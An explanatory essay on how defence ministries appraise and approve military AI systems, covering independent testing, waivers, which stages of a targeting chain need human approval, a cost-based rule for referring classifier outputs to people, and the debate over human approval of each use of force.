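Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. Under the directive, each of the ministry's main organisations appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how the organisation applies the ministry's ethical principles to AI. Project teams have to plan testing across a system's whole life. Military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the ministry's think tank, carry out the Article 36 reviews. An outsider can therefore easily find out who is responsible, but the senior officer works for the organisation that wants the system.

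In France, the defence procurement agency (DGA) establishes whether equipment meets its technical requirements, and the service that will use it then decides whether it is ready for operations. AMIAD, the ministerial agency for defence AI, was created in 2024 and brings together specialists that the DGA and the services might otherwise lack. It also develops AI systems. If AMIAD had built the hypothetical classifier, the ministry would need other people to appraise it, and they could be hard to find because few experts in the field hold security clearances.

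Australia adopted a defence AI policy in March 2026. Like Britain and France, it is a party to Additional Protocol I, so a change of national policy can't release it from the duty to review new weapons. In a 2019 paper for a United Nations expert group, Australia had already described a "system of control" for autonomous weapons. Its checks begin with design and testing, continue through training and command orders, and end with an evaluation after each operation, so control doesn't depend on any single approval.

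In the United States, some of the most senior officials decide whether to field autonomous weapons, while the organisations that buy decision-support software decide on most of it themselves. The British approach covers more kinds of AI, though less senior officials often make the decision. Senior officials can refuse a system that everyone below them wants, but they see few systems and depend on summaries. An officer closer to the project sees more of the evidence but is under more pressure to approve.

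European Union law doesn't fill the gaps for France. The AI Act exempts systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. But if the supplier of the vehicle classifier also sells it to a city for traffic control, the Act covers that use. The city could then have stronger legal guarantees about the same software than the army has, unless the army writes its own guarantees into the contract.

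### What independence adds

An appraiser needs to know a system well and be free to reject it, and few people meet both conditions. The developer's engineers know the most about the system, including where the training images came from and which faults they found late. But the company earns nothing from a rejection, and even scrupulous engineers tend to test for the failures they thought of during design.

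The procurement office can demand access to the model, which gives it a great advantage over outsiders. However, it chose the supplier and answers for the schedule, so a bad result reflects partly on its own work. The unit that will use the classifier knows the valley and the enemy better than the office or outsiders do. Its soldiers care about a missed rocket launcher because it may kill them. They have less reason to worry about a wrongly listed lorry, because most of the danger falls on its driver, who has no part in the appraisal.

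The Nimrod case shows that an outside adviser may not be enough. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared most of the safety case, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to do that job properly. He also criticised the ministry's own project team. Each of the three organisations could assume that another had done the careful reading. Britain set up a separate regulator for military aviation in 2010.

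In 1983 the US Congress created an office to oversee operational tests independently of the services that buy the weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to reduce its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. Some of its work may well have been redundant, but an office of 46 people can examine only a few programmes closely, and the Defense Department is buying more software that needs such scrutiny.

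Independent appraisers can also lose access to the models they test. A War on the Rocks commentary notes that British evaluators can test American companies' most advanced models only through trust and goodwill, which gives them a reason to avoid offending the supplier. The commentary calls for mandatory testing, which would help if the law also gave appraisers a right to access the model. Better data would help too. Britain obtained some in August 2026 through an agreement to train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data.

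Independent experts take time to learn a system, may need security clearances, and sometimes insist on tests that have little to do with its use. A ministry can reduce the delay by bringing them in before the design is finished. It should also let them report directly to the authority that makes the decision. If their findings reach the authority through the project manager, "fails on white pick-ups" can easily become "performance varies by vehicle type".

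### What delay costs

Appraisal takes time, and soldiers may die while they wait for a weapon that would have protected them. Suppose that drone attacks kill an average of one person a month at a base, and that a new automatic gun would prevent half of these deaths. A four-month delay for appraisal would then lead to two deaths that the gun would have prevented. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the gun has a fault that would make it shoot down a friendly helicopter with twelve people on board, and that the appraisal would certainly find the fault. On average, the appraisal would save 1.2 lives, fewer than the two lost to the delay. If the chance of the fault is 20 per cent, the appraisal would save 2.4 lives, which justifies the delay.

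The decision depends on a probability that nobody knows well before the appraisal, but the authority has options between a four-month appraisal and none. Testers could spend one month on how the gun recognises friendly aircraft, and the base could then use it only when no helicopters are flying. This would lose half a life on average and, if everyone keeps to the restriction, remove most of the danger.

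The US Department of War has tried to speed up its approval processes for counter-drone weapons, which *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes as "historically lengthy". A departmental release, carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, describes a memorandum directing authorities to treat delay as an operational risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once lawyers have the necessary information. If an authority doesn't act on a request within 30 days, the applicant notifies the secretary's office.

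Some of these changes save time with little loss of safety. The services will no longer repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. They will also share completed legal reviews. Both measures depend on officials correctly judging whether a use is the same. A gun that passed its review on a remote desert range is being put to a different use if it is fielded beside a civilian airport, even if its configuration is unchanged.

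An authority that refuses a request must document its reasons and send them to a joint task force, but the release mentions no such duty for an authority that approves one. This difference could also distort decisions, because a busy official may find it easier to approve. Requiring a short written argument for either decision would remove that incentive and give investigators a useful record if an approval later turned out to be wrong.

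The people at the base benefit from having the gun early and also face many of its possible errors. As with the Ukrainian drones, the case for speed is weaker for a system that selects targets on the ground, where civilians bear much of the risk.

### Conditional approval

An authority can approve a system on narrower terms than its buyer requested. The counter-drone memorandum allows interim, conditional or time-limited approval when tests support a finding of low or manageable risk. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency similarly argues for accrediting models for specific uses instead of declaring them "safe for government" in general.

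The best conditions address a particular doubt in the assurance case. For the invented classifier, the authority could require the unit to count white pick-ups each week and stop using the list for strikes if the pick-ups exceed 29 per cent of civilian traffic. It could also ban use after heavy rain until testers have more images. An instruction to "use with caution" achieves little, because nobody can tell whether the unit has followed it.

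Software can enforce some conditions, for instance by hiding proposals outside the approved valley or after dark. The authority should still expect pressure to relax the limits. After three months without a known accident, the unit will probably ask to use the classifier in the next valley, and may offer those three months as evidence. That evidence is weak if nobody checked whether the vehicles on the list were military.

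### Waivers and urgent fielding

A conditional approval limits use to what the evidence supports, while a waiver lets a project go ahead without some of the evidence or approvals that the rules require. A waiver does not reduce the hazard, and it leaves the authority knowing less about it.

Under the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. This limit is sensible because urgency doesn't change whether a weapon is lawful, though it may give a commander good reason to accept more risk to his own troops from a weapon that has had less scrutiny.

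*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* now requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing one of these waivers. The department must describe the weapon, give its reasons and state how long it expects the waiver to last. The section also adds legal reviews to the department's reports on lethal autonomous weapons. Lawfare says this gives Congress more insight into the department's legal analysis.

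Notice after the fact can't stop the first use of a weapon. The section requires the department only to estimate a waiver's duration and sets no maximum. It also doesn't cover cases in which the department never needed a waiver. If officials decide that a targeting system is decision support, or that it falls under one of the directive's exemptions, they can field it without senior review or notice to Congress under this section. That classification deserves a written justification as much as a waiver does.

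Civilian agencies have waivers too, and some are broader. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the chief AI officer of the US Department of Homeland Security can waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses. The officer must consult relevant officials and document the technical and operational reasons, and can't waive requirements of law or governmentwide policy. The officer can also approve uses of AI, so the same person may be able to waive the rule against a use and authorise it.

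Urgent fielding is easier to defend when someone is responsible for completing the missing work by a set date. Suppose a brigade under rocket fire receives the classifier after two weeks of tests instead of six months. The authority could limit it to pointing a second camera, fund the remaining tests at once, and name an officer who must withdraw the classifier if the results don't arrive on time. The temporary use would generate images for the appraisal, and patrols could check some of the labels on the ground. Without a funded plan, the testers move on to other projects when the emergency ends, and the brigade keeps a classifier that nobody has finished examining.

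## Which stages need a person's approval

An authority that deploys a system on condition that a person approves its output must specify which outputs need approval. The hypothetical surveillance chain handles 10,000 vehicles a day and produces a result at every stage, from the first image to the damage assessment. A small team can't approve every result, so the project has to choose the stages where approval would prevent the most harm.

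### Four functions to automate separately

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model in 2000 that helps designers decide which stages need a person's approval. It divides the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function can be automated to a different degree, on a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to people. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion only if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the suggestion in time.

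In the hypothetical chain, the camera acquires information. Detection falls between acquisition and analysis. An analyst can still notice a vehicle the software did not mark if she sees the full image with boxes drawn on it, but not if she receives only the boxed fragments. Classification and prioritisation are analysis, recommendation selects a decision, and launching the weapon carries it out. Damage assessment then begins a new round of acquisition and analysis.

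A supplier who promises that a person stays in control may mean only the fourth function. The promise would be literally true even if software did nearly all the work of the other three and an officer pressed the launch button.

### What makes a stage critical

Five tests help to identify the stages where an error would be most dangerous:

- Severe harm: an error could kill or seriously injure someone, as it could at almost every stage of a chain that ends in a strike.
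- Irreversibility: nobody can undo the result. A missile strike is the obvious case, but a drone that saves storage by deleting every image without a detection also destroys evidence for good.
- Hidden errors: later stages have no means of detecting the mistake. The recommendation software receives the label "military" without the information it would need to question it.
- Legal judgement: the law gives the decision to a person. A commander, for example, has to judge whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm.
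- Unfamiliar conditions: the system is working outside the conditions that experts appraised. A stage that runs safely without approval in July may need it after the first snow.

Civil law has clearer examples of legal judgement than the law of war, where states disagree over whether a person must approve each use of force. Barot explains that Article 47 of the French Data Protection Act rules out judicial decisions based on automated processing (*Human supervision and decision-support systems*, 2024). Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, with exceptions for consent, contracts and cases the law expressly allows.

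A stage needs a person's approval if the law reserves its decision for a person. Otherwise, a stage should require approval if an error could cause severe harm and either nobody could reverse it or later stages couldn't detect it. In unfamiliar conditions, it is safer to require approval at any stage that could cause severe harm, or to stop using the system.

### Whether a person can help

A critical stage may still be a poor place for human validation. The person needs enough time, information that doesn't come from the system, the competence to interpret it and the power to refuse. If any of these is missing, approval delays the chain and gives little protection.

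Time also affects how people use their other advantages. Barot reports that people with very little time to decide tend to follow the algorithm's suggestion closely, to save mental effort. An officer short of time may therefore not use a patrol's report even when she has it.

Competence depends on the question. An image analyst may be the best person to tell a launch tube from an irrigation pipe but have no training in estimating civilian casualties, while a lawyer may have the opposite strengths. If both decisions go to the most senior officer present, the person making them may be good at neither.

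A reviewer needs more than a "reject" button to have the power to refuse. According to Barot, the European AI Act requires human oversight to let a person detect errors, depart from the system's output or interrupt the system. But the reviewer still has a strong reason to approve if her superiors blame the algorithm for errors she approves and blame her for targets she lets go. A unit can reduce this pressure by examining wrong approvals as closely as wrong refusals.

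When a stage is critical but human review can't help, the project needs a different safeguard. It might build in a block, such as one that stops the weapon from attacking hospitals marked on a map, or restrict the system to places where an error would do less harm. Sometimes the project should not use the system.

### The surveillance chain, stage by stage

Applying both sets of tests to the invented chain gives the following results:

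| Stage | Why an error matters | Whether a person can help | Suitable approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image capture | A frozen or misaligned picture misleads every later stage | Nobody can watch every frame, but automatic checks can catch many faults | The flight plan, but no individual images |
| Detection | Later stages never receive a missed vehicle | An analyst would have to search the whole landscape | None for individual images; analysts search a daily sample |
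| Classification | Later stages treat the label as a fact | Yes, for selected vehicles and with a second source | Doubtful labels, and any label about to support a strike |
| Prioritisation | Nobody may look at vehicles low on the list | An officer can reorder the list but can't recalculate every score | The ranking method, with freedom to depart from it |
| Recommendation | A strike may follow, and the commander has legal judgements to make | Yes, for about a dozen proposals a day | Every proposal |
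| Strike | Nobody can reverse it | Only with fresh information and a weapon that can still abort | An approval that expires after a few minutes |
| Damage assessment | A wreck listed as intact may become a target again | Yes, because there is usually time to ask a patrol | Every "intact" result that would return a vehicle to the list |

A critical stage doesn't always need a person's approval. In detection, for example, soldiers may die if the software misses a rocket launcher, but a miss produces no output for a person to approve. The unit can only look for misses by having analysts search some images from scratch and comparing their results with the software's. If the analysts find more misses than predicted in the appraisal, the unit can lower the detector's threshold or stop relying on it.

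Damage assessment, by contrast, produces outputs that a person can approve, and checking them takes little work. If the unit hits a dozen vehicles and the software lists three as intact, an analyst needs to check only those three.

### An early label and the final button

Suppose the classifier labels five of the 100 military vehicles as civilian one day. An officer who never made a mistake when approving launches would prevent every wrong strike, but the system would never show her those five vehicles.

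An early error also changes the question she has to answer. If the screen labels a farmer's lorry a missile carrier, she may spend ten minutes weighing the military value of destroying it against the danger to a nearby house. She could reason well and still approve a strike that kills the farmer, because the lorry had no military value. To prevent this, she would have to recheck the classification, probably with less evidence than the image analyst had.

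The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar problem in December 2023. The German company SCHUFA gave banks a creditworthiness score for each customer, and bank employees formally made the final decision on whether to lend. According to Barot, the employees systematically relied on the score and never contested it. The score therefore settled the result, and the Court treated it as an automated decision.

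In its *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, the French Defence Ethics Committee likewise wants legal review "de bout en bout" (from end to end), not only at the final stage. It names identification and classification, as well as opening fire, as functions that particularly need this review.

The unit can't independently check all 199 labels on the military list in a day, but if the software ranks the vehicles first, an analyst can check the labels of the top dozen before the recommendation software uses them. A different person can then decide whether to strike. This second review is useful even if the label was right, because a bus may have parked next to the tank since the analyst checked it.

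### A rule for referring cases

At the classification stage, a person should see some outputs and not others. The project can set a referral threshold by comparing the expected cost of leaving a case to the software with that of sending it to a person. The calculation needs four quantities:

- p is the probability that the software's output is wrong.
- h is the probability that the result is still wrong after a person reviews it, whether she missed the software's error or made one of her own.
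- L is the loss from an error.
- c is the cost of the review, including the delay.

If the software handles the case alone, the expected loss is pL. If a person reviews it, the expected loss is hL + c. Referral is therefore worthwhile when

pL > hL + c

or, after rearranging,

p − h > c / L

Suppose an error costs 1,000 units, a review costs 5, and one result in 100 is still wrong after review. The ratio of review cost to error cost, c / L, is then 0.005. Adding the 0.01 error rate that remains after review gives a threshold of 0.015, and the software should refer every case whose error probability p is above it. At p = 0.02, leaving the case to the software costs 20 units on average, and reviewing it costs 15. At p = 0.012, leaving it to the software costs 12 and reviewing it still costs 15, so the review isn't worth its cost. Below p = 0.01, even a free review would introduce more errors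 than it removed.

With these numbers, the rule would refer all 199 vehicles to the analyst, because even the most reliable labels on the invented military list had a p of 0.05 (95 per cent were correct). That is reasonable for a list used for strikes. If the unit uses the same labels only to point a second camera, L might be 20 units. The threshold would then be 0.26, and the 60 most reliable labels would need no review.

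The two kinds of wrong label may also need different thresholds. Suppose wrongly calling a vehicle military counts as a loss of 1,000 units and wrongly calling one civilian counts as a loss of 100. If the loss from each review and the remaining error rate stay the same, the software should refer a "military" label above p = 0.015 and a "civilian" label above p = 0.06. The two losses could easily be reversed for a camp under rocket fire, where a missed launcher might kill dozens of people.

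If a unit has too few analysts to review every case above the threshold, it can start with the cases that offer the largest expected benefit, (p − h)L − c. But if the output could lead to a strike, the remaining cases should wait for an analyst instead of being approved by the software.

The basic rule also leaves out the loss from waiting. Suppose a vehicle's label has p = 0.3, review would reduce the risk to 0.1, and letting the vehicle go would mean a loss of 60 units. With the original values of L and c, the expected loss is 300 for acting on the label, 105 for reviewing it and 60 for letting the vehicle go. Letting it go is the best choice, so an officer needs to be able to abandon a target as well as approve it.

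### From the reject option to learning to defer

The rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a problem of statistical inference and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct answers. Highleyman (1962) described a simple version in which every error carries the same penalty, every rejection carries a smaller one, and correct answers carry none. The best policy is then to reject a character when the probability of misreading it exceeds the rejection penalty divided by the error penalty. Setting h to zero in the referral rule gives the same result.

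*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states that a system should reject a case when its expected loss is at least as large as the cost of rejecting it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and a rejection cost of 0.2. The classifier answers "positive" if the probability of that class is above 0.8 and "negative" if it is below 0.2, and otherwise rejects the case. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer, so developers don't need an exact probability for every case, as long as they know which side of each threshold it falls on.

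*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two reasons for rejecting a case. The case may be ambiguous, as when two kinds of lorry look the same from above. More training images won't help if the difference isn't visible in the picture. Or the case may be novel, like the snowplough absent from the training data. The referral rule alone could miss a novel case, because the estimated p for that case may be low.

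One remedy is a filter that compares each new image with the training data before the classifier runs. Hendrickx and colleagues note that developers can add such a filter to an existing model and that it makes the reason for a rejection clear. But the filter can't use the classifier's output, so it won't catch familiar-looking cases that the classifier often gets wrong. The invented chain therefore needs both the filter, for snowploughs, and the referral threshold, for ambiguous lorries.

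Early work on rejection mostly left out what happened to a case after the model declined to decide it. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) introduced "learning to defer", in which the system takes account of the person who will receive the case. If a model is uncertain about a group of people but the judge is very inaccurate or biased about them, it may be better to let the model decide. This is why the referral rule subtracts h.

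The same idea can help a unit choose between reviewers. In an experiment in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), software could send images to three simulated experts, each based on labels from a group of real people with added noise. The software received a penalty whenever the expert it consulted made an error, plus a fixed penalty of 5 per cent of that amount for every consultation. It learned to send images to the more suitable experts. In the surveillance chain, an image analyst might be the better reviewer for camouflage, and a liaison officer for a column of vehicles leaving a flooded village.

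Having either a machine or a person decide each case can waste information they hold between them. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with an artificial task in which the machine has one clue and the person has another. There are four equally common answers, and each clue narrows them to two, so the machine and the person are each right half the time. A system that picks one of them to decide each case is also right half the time, but combining the clues gives the right answer every time. When the classifier refers a lorry, the officer should therefore be able to use the image as well as the traffic report, and testers should measure h under those conditions.

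### Where the rule breaks down

The rule works only as well as the estimate of p. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that these probabilities are hard to estimate, especially with deep neural networks, which image classifiers typically use. If the classifier's confidence scores are badly calibrated, its most dangerous mistakes may fall below the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds can help if the classifier is overconfident about missile carriers but not about tanks, though someone has to discover that through testing.

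Costs are at least as hard to estimate. Hu (2011) observes in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* that the cost of an error may be known from the application, but the cost of a rejection is generally unknown. Different sets of costs can also produce the same classifier. In the worked example, costs of 1,000 and 5 give the same threshold as costs of 10,000 and 50. Designers should therefore record their assumptions, because nobody can tell from the threshold what value they placed on a life.

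Some developers limit how many cases the software may reject, so that they don't have to decide how much weight to give a rejection. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes such methods and proposes one with two separate limits. A limit is practical when an office can review, say, 200 cases a day. But it is then based on the size of the staff rather than a judgement about risk, and the riskiest 200 cases may include only a fraction of those that need a person.

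The rule can be useful even to the many people who would object to putting a number on a civilian's death. As L grows, c / L approaches zero, and the software should refer every case in which a person would reduce the chance of error. The formula can also reveal a bad threshold. If a unit refers only cases with p above 0.1 when h is 0.01, it is treating a wrong strike as about 11 times as bad as a review, which few commanders would defend in public. The calculation can't override a law that requires a person to decide.

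The value of h is probably the easiest to get wrong, because images that are hard for the software may also be hard for the analyst. Suppose an image of a dusty lorry has p = 0.02 and the analyst's usual h is 0.01, so the rule sends it to her. If her h is actually 0.018 for dusty images, the gain is too small to justify the review.

People's error rates also change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases that they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74 per cent in the early morning to 71.70 per cent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks whether an expert's recent answers were correct and adjusts which cases it sends to that expert. It beat standard methods in tests with simulated experts whose accuracy changed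 over time.

This approach needs feedback, which is much easier to get for photographs than for vehicles in enemy territory. It could also mislead a unit, because when an officer is tired, h rises and the rule sends her fewer cases, leaving more to the software. That is sensible for sorting photographs, but for strikes the commander should replace her or wait until she has rested.

### Three ways to give approval

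Once a project team has chosen a stage, it must choose the form of approval. A person can approve each output, approve a class of actions in advance for a set area and time, or supervise the system with power to veto its actions. Strictly speaking, only the first is human validation, because the other two let the system act on outputs that nobody has individually approved.

The most important practical difference between approval and a veto arises when the person does nothing. Suppose an officer checking proposed strikes catches nine in ten of the wrong ones she looks at, but has time to look at only half of all proposals. If each strike needs her approval, the unchecked half wait, and about 5 per cent of wrong proposals lead to a strike. If strikes go ahead unless she vetoes them, the unchecked half also go ahead, and about 55 per cent of wrong proposals lead to a strike, with the same officer,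 software and screen.

If a radio link fails, a system that needs approval for each output stops, while one that a person can only veto continues unsupervised unless its designers have made it stop. Stopping is usually safer when the target is a parked lorry, because delay does little harm. But it may be fatal for a defensive system, so a veto suits such a system better if one person can follow everything it does and intervene in time.

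Approving strikes in advance gives the officer time to think. She might authorise strikes on any rocket launcher that fires from a particular hillside during the next 30 minutes. The firing is evidence that doesn't depend on the image classifier, and she can check beforehand whether civilians live there. But a mistake in her order could affect every strike made under it. She therefore needs to limit the area, time, type of target and number of attacks, and to say what would end the approval early.

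The boundary between approving one target and approving a class of targets can be unclear. A case study by the European Defence Agency describes a drone operator who faces enemy armoured vehicles and radio jamming. She confirms the autonomous mode and the vehicle she wants to hit. The video then cuts out several hundred metres from the vehicle, after which she can't call off the attack. The drone can't tell friend from foe, because both sides use similar equipment.

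The agency asks what the drone would do if it lost track of the vehicle. It might look for the same vehicle or for another one. If it looked for another, it could attack any similar vehicle in view, including one from the operator's own side, even though she approved only one target. The designers have to settle this before the flight, and the operator has to know the answer before she confirms. The agency calls this arrangement "human-before-the-loop" because people set the rules while they can still influence the result.

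### Missile defence

Missile defence leaves even less time. Suppose a ship's radar detects a low-flying missile 25 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. It will hit the ship in about 83 seconds. The software needs 10 seconds to confirm its course, and an interceptor must launch at least 15 seconds before impact. That leaves 58 seconds for a person to approve the launch. An officer who takes 15 seconds over each decision can approve three interceptions, so if eight missiles arrive together, she will run out of time for the other five. If the missiles fly at 900 metres a second, she has less than three seconds, which is too little time to make one decision.

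Her judgement has to come earlier, because a faster screen wouldn't solve this problem and a veto on each interception would leave her just as little time to decide. She might authorise the ship to intercept, in one sector and for the next two hours, anything that flies towards it below 50 metres and faster than 250 metres a second. An airliner would be far too high to meet these conditions at cruising height and far too slow when coming in to land.

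A friendly jet returning low and fast could meet all of them. Before she gives the order, the officer can check flight plans, close the sector to friendly aircraft and set aside a separate corridor for their return. She can also keep one control that stops all interceptions. If a friendly pilot calls for help, she can press it in a second or two without assessing eight missiles separately. But this leaves the ship exposed to any real missiles, so it is a last resort.

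This arrangement relies more on expert appraisal. The *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* recognises that commanders may be mentally overloaded in such situations, and says that decision aids must then be robust enough to offer reliable "solutions réflexes" (reflex solutions). For the ship, appraisers would have to test the exact conditions in the officer's order against missiles, decoys, friendly jets and civilian aircraft. If she changes the minimum speed to 150 metres a second on the day, the test results may no longer apply.

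Software should end the authorisation after two hours, or sooner if the ship leaves the area, because an officer may forget to cancel it during an attack. She can renew it if the danger continues. If a single unidentified aircraft approaches slowly the next morning, she has several minutes to call its pilot and consult air traffic control, so the ship should not fire without her approval.

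## Whether a person must approve each use of force

The officer on the ship authorises a class of interceptions before any missile appears. Few people object when the targets are missiles. Attacking vehicles, buildings and people on land in the same way is much more controversial, because an order given in advance may cover somebody the officer never considered.

### Three positions

The strictest position is that a person must approve every target. Its supporters argue that only someone who examines the specific attack can judge whether it is lawful, and that killing is too grave a decision to leave to a machine. Ukraine's declared policy is close to this. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the country officially fields no system that can select and engage targets without a person.

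A middle position requires human judgement suited to the context. A commander may exercise that judgement before the attack by limiting the type of target, the area and the duration. Supporters of this position argue that a commander can exercise all the judgement required by law in giving a careful order. Many governments hold some version of this view, but they disagree about how tight the limits must be.

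On the most permissive view, a person's approval is a good practice that commanders may drop when it becomes too great a disadvantage, for example because the enemy jams the radio link, attacks too fast, or has already abandoned such restraint. The premise is that a side can lose a war by following a rule its enemy ignores. In Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), an unnamed British defence official says that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop."

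The middle and permissive positions both allow a weapon to attack something that nobody has individually approved. They differ when a commander can't set limits that would protect civilians. The middle position requires her to call off the attack, while the permissive position lets her go ahead if the need is great enough.

### Official positions

The 2023 text of US Directive 3000.09, which President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to update, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The policy therefore belongs to the middle position, but the word "appropriate" leaves much open to interpretation. An article in Small Wars Journal recommends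 that the Pentagon specify when commanders can take people out of the decision, especially under jamming.

France distinguishes fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it rejects, from lethal weapons with some autonomy, which it may use. The French Defence Ethics Committee drew this distinction in an opinion of April 2021. It defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that could change its own rules of operation beyond a set framework and act without any assessment of the situation by human command. Command may delegate even identification and engagement to a weapon of the permitted kind, within limits of time and space and under conditions that command has set. Most real weapons are therefore far from the forbidden category. For example, a drone that searches one valley for tanks for an hour, under a commander's order, could be permitted.

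Britain's position is less clear. On 1 June 2026 Semafor, relaying the Financial Times, reported that British defence officials were considering lifting requirements that people always choose targets. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, later told Parliament that Britain would use autonomous weapons with "context-appropriate human involvement" and that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions on force, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. His answer doesn't contradict the report, because human involvement could be context-appropriate without a person choosing each target. A British statement at a United Nations meeting in September welcomed progress on the subject but did not address the choice of targets either.

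The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is stricter than these governments, but it doesn't demand approval of every target. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow autonomous weapons against objects only if the objects are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. The campaign Stop Killer Robots similarly wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

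### Judgement under the law of war

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. The rule of proportionality also forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Both judgements require more than recognising shapes. From above, a man raising his hands to surrender may look like a man raising a weapon, and the advantage of destroying a bridge depends on whether the enemy still needs it. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law, since they might also strike wounded or surrendering soldiers.

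Defenders of the middle position reply that the law binds the people who plan and order an attack. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* records an earlier attempt at agreement along these lines. It placed obligations on states and individuals, "not machines", and had commanders exercise judgement partly through constraints on the weapon. A commander who shells a hillside also makes her judgement beforehand and can't recall the shells. If that is lawful, it is hard to see why she could never send a weapon to search the same hillside for rocket launchers.

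A shell lands within a minute or so, but a drone may search for hours. In that time the judgement behind the order can go out of date, and an order that was careful when given can become reckless. If civilian vehicles cross the search area at random, on average once every ten hours, the chance that at least one crosses is about 5 per cent during a 30-minute authorisation and about 91 per cent during a 24-hour one.

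The ICRC's restriction to military objectives by nature addresses this problem. A bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may have gone back to carrying ordinary passengers by the time the weapon strikes, whereas a tank remains a military objective. The restriction has a military disadvantage, since an autonomous weapon could not attack an ordinary lorry full of ammunition or a house in use as a headquarters. But a person could still approve such attacks one by one, and her knowledge of the situation is most useful in these cases.

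### Responsibility

If a person approves each strike, investigators know whom to question first. Without that approval, responsibility may be spread among several people. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* gives the example of a weapon that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one after learning from battlefield data. The commander who authorised it, the operator who switched it on, the developers who designed it, the engineers who trained the model and the authority that certified it can each blame another. Small Wars Journal adds that a weapon without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, so investigators may be unable to establish even what happened.

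But the commander who released the weapon is identifiable too, and commanders already answer for attacks they order. Approval also does not guarantee that anybody will be punished, because a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, and an officer who honestly accepts a wrong label would usually not have committed one. Approval can even protect the people most at fault. If a ministry fields a classifier it knows is bad at recognising white pick-ups, and an officer has ten seconds to contradict it, an inquiry that stops at the officer will miss the officials who are more to blame.

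This argument supports good records more than it supports approval of each target. Every authorisation should name the person who gave it, set written limits and identify the software version, and the weapon should carry a recorder if it may survive or transmit its data. Records are not enough when the commander could not have predicted the weapon's behaviour, because it would be unfair to blame her but someone must still be held responsible. This is one reason the ICRC also wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

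### Dignity

Some people would object to machines killing people even if they never broke the law. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". On this view, a person who may die is owed a decision by someone who understands death and could still show mercy. Test results can't settle this objection because it doesn't depend on how accurate the weapons are.

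A sceptic can answer that war rarely meets this standard now. A gunner who fires at map coordinates never sees the people under the shell, and a pilot may see only warm shapes on a screen. If a machine would kill fewer civilians, insisting on a human decision means accepting more deaths so that a person decides who is killed. Many of the additional victims would presumably have preferred to let the machine decide and survive.

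The reply is a strong argument against a rule that covers every weapon, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Societies accept some limits on killing that don't depend on counting deaths, and most states have joined a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which also kill when a person sets off a sensor. The comparison is limited, because the mines were banned mainly for their toll on civilians. The dignity argument also doesn't apply to a ship that shoots down missiles, so it is best understood as a reason to treat people differently from objects as targets, as the ICRC proposes.

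### Whether machines make fewer mistakes

Unlike soldiers, machines do not get tired, frightened or angry. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that some experts think future weapons should be required to have AI, because a weapon that can check its target before striking is safer than a shell that hits whatever is below. Russia made a similar argument at a United Nations meeting in September 2026, saying that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm done by their use.

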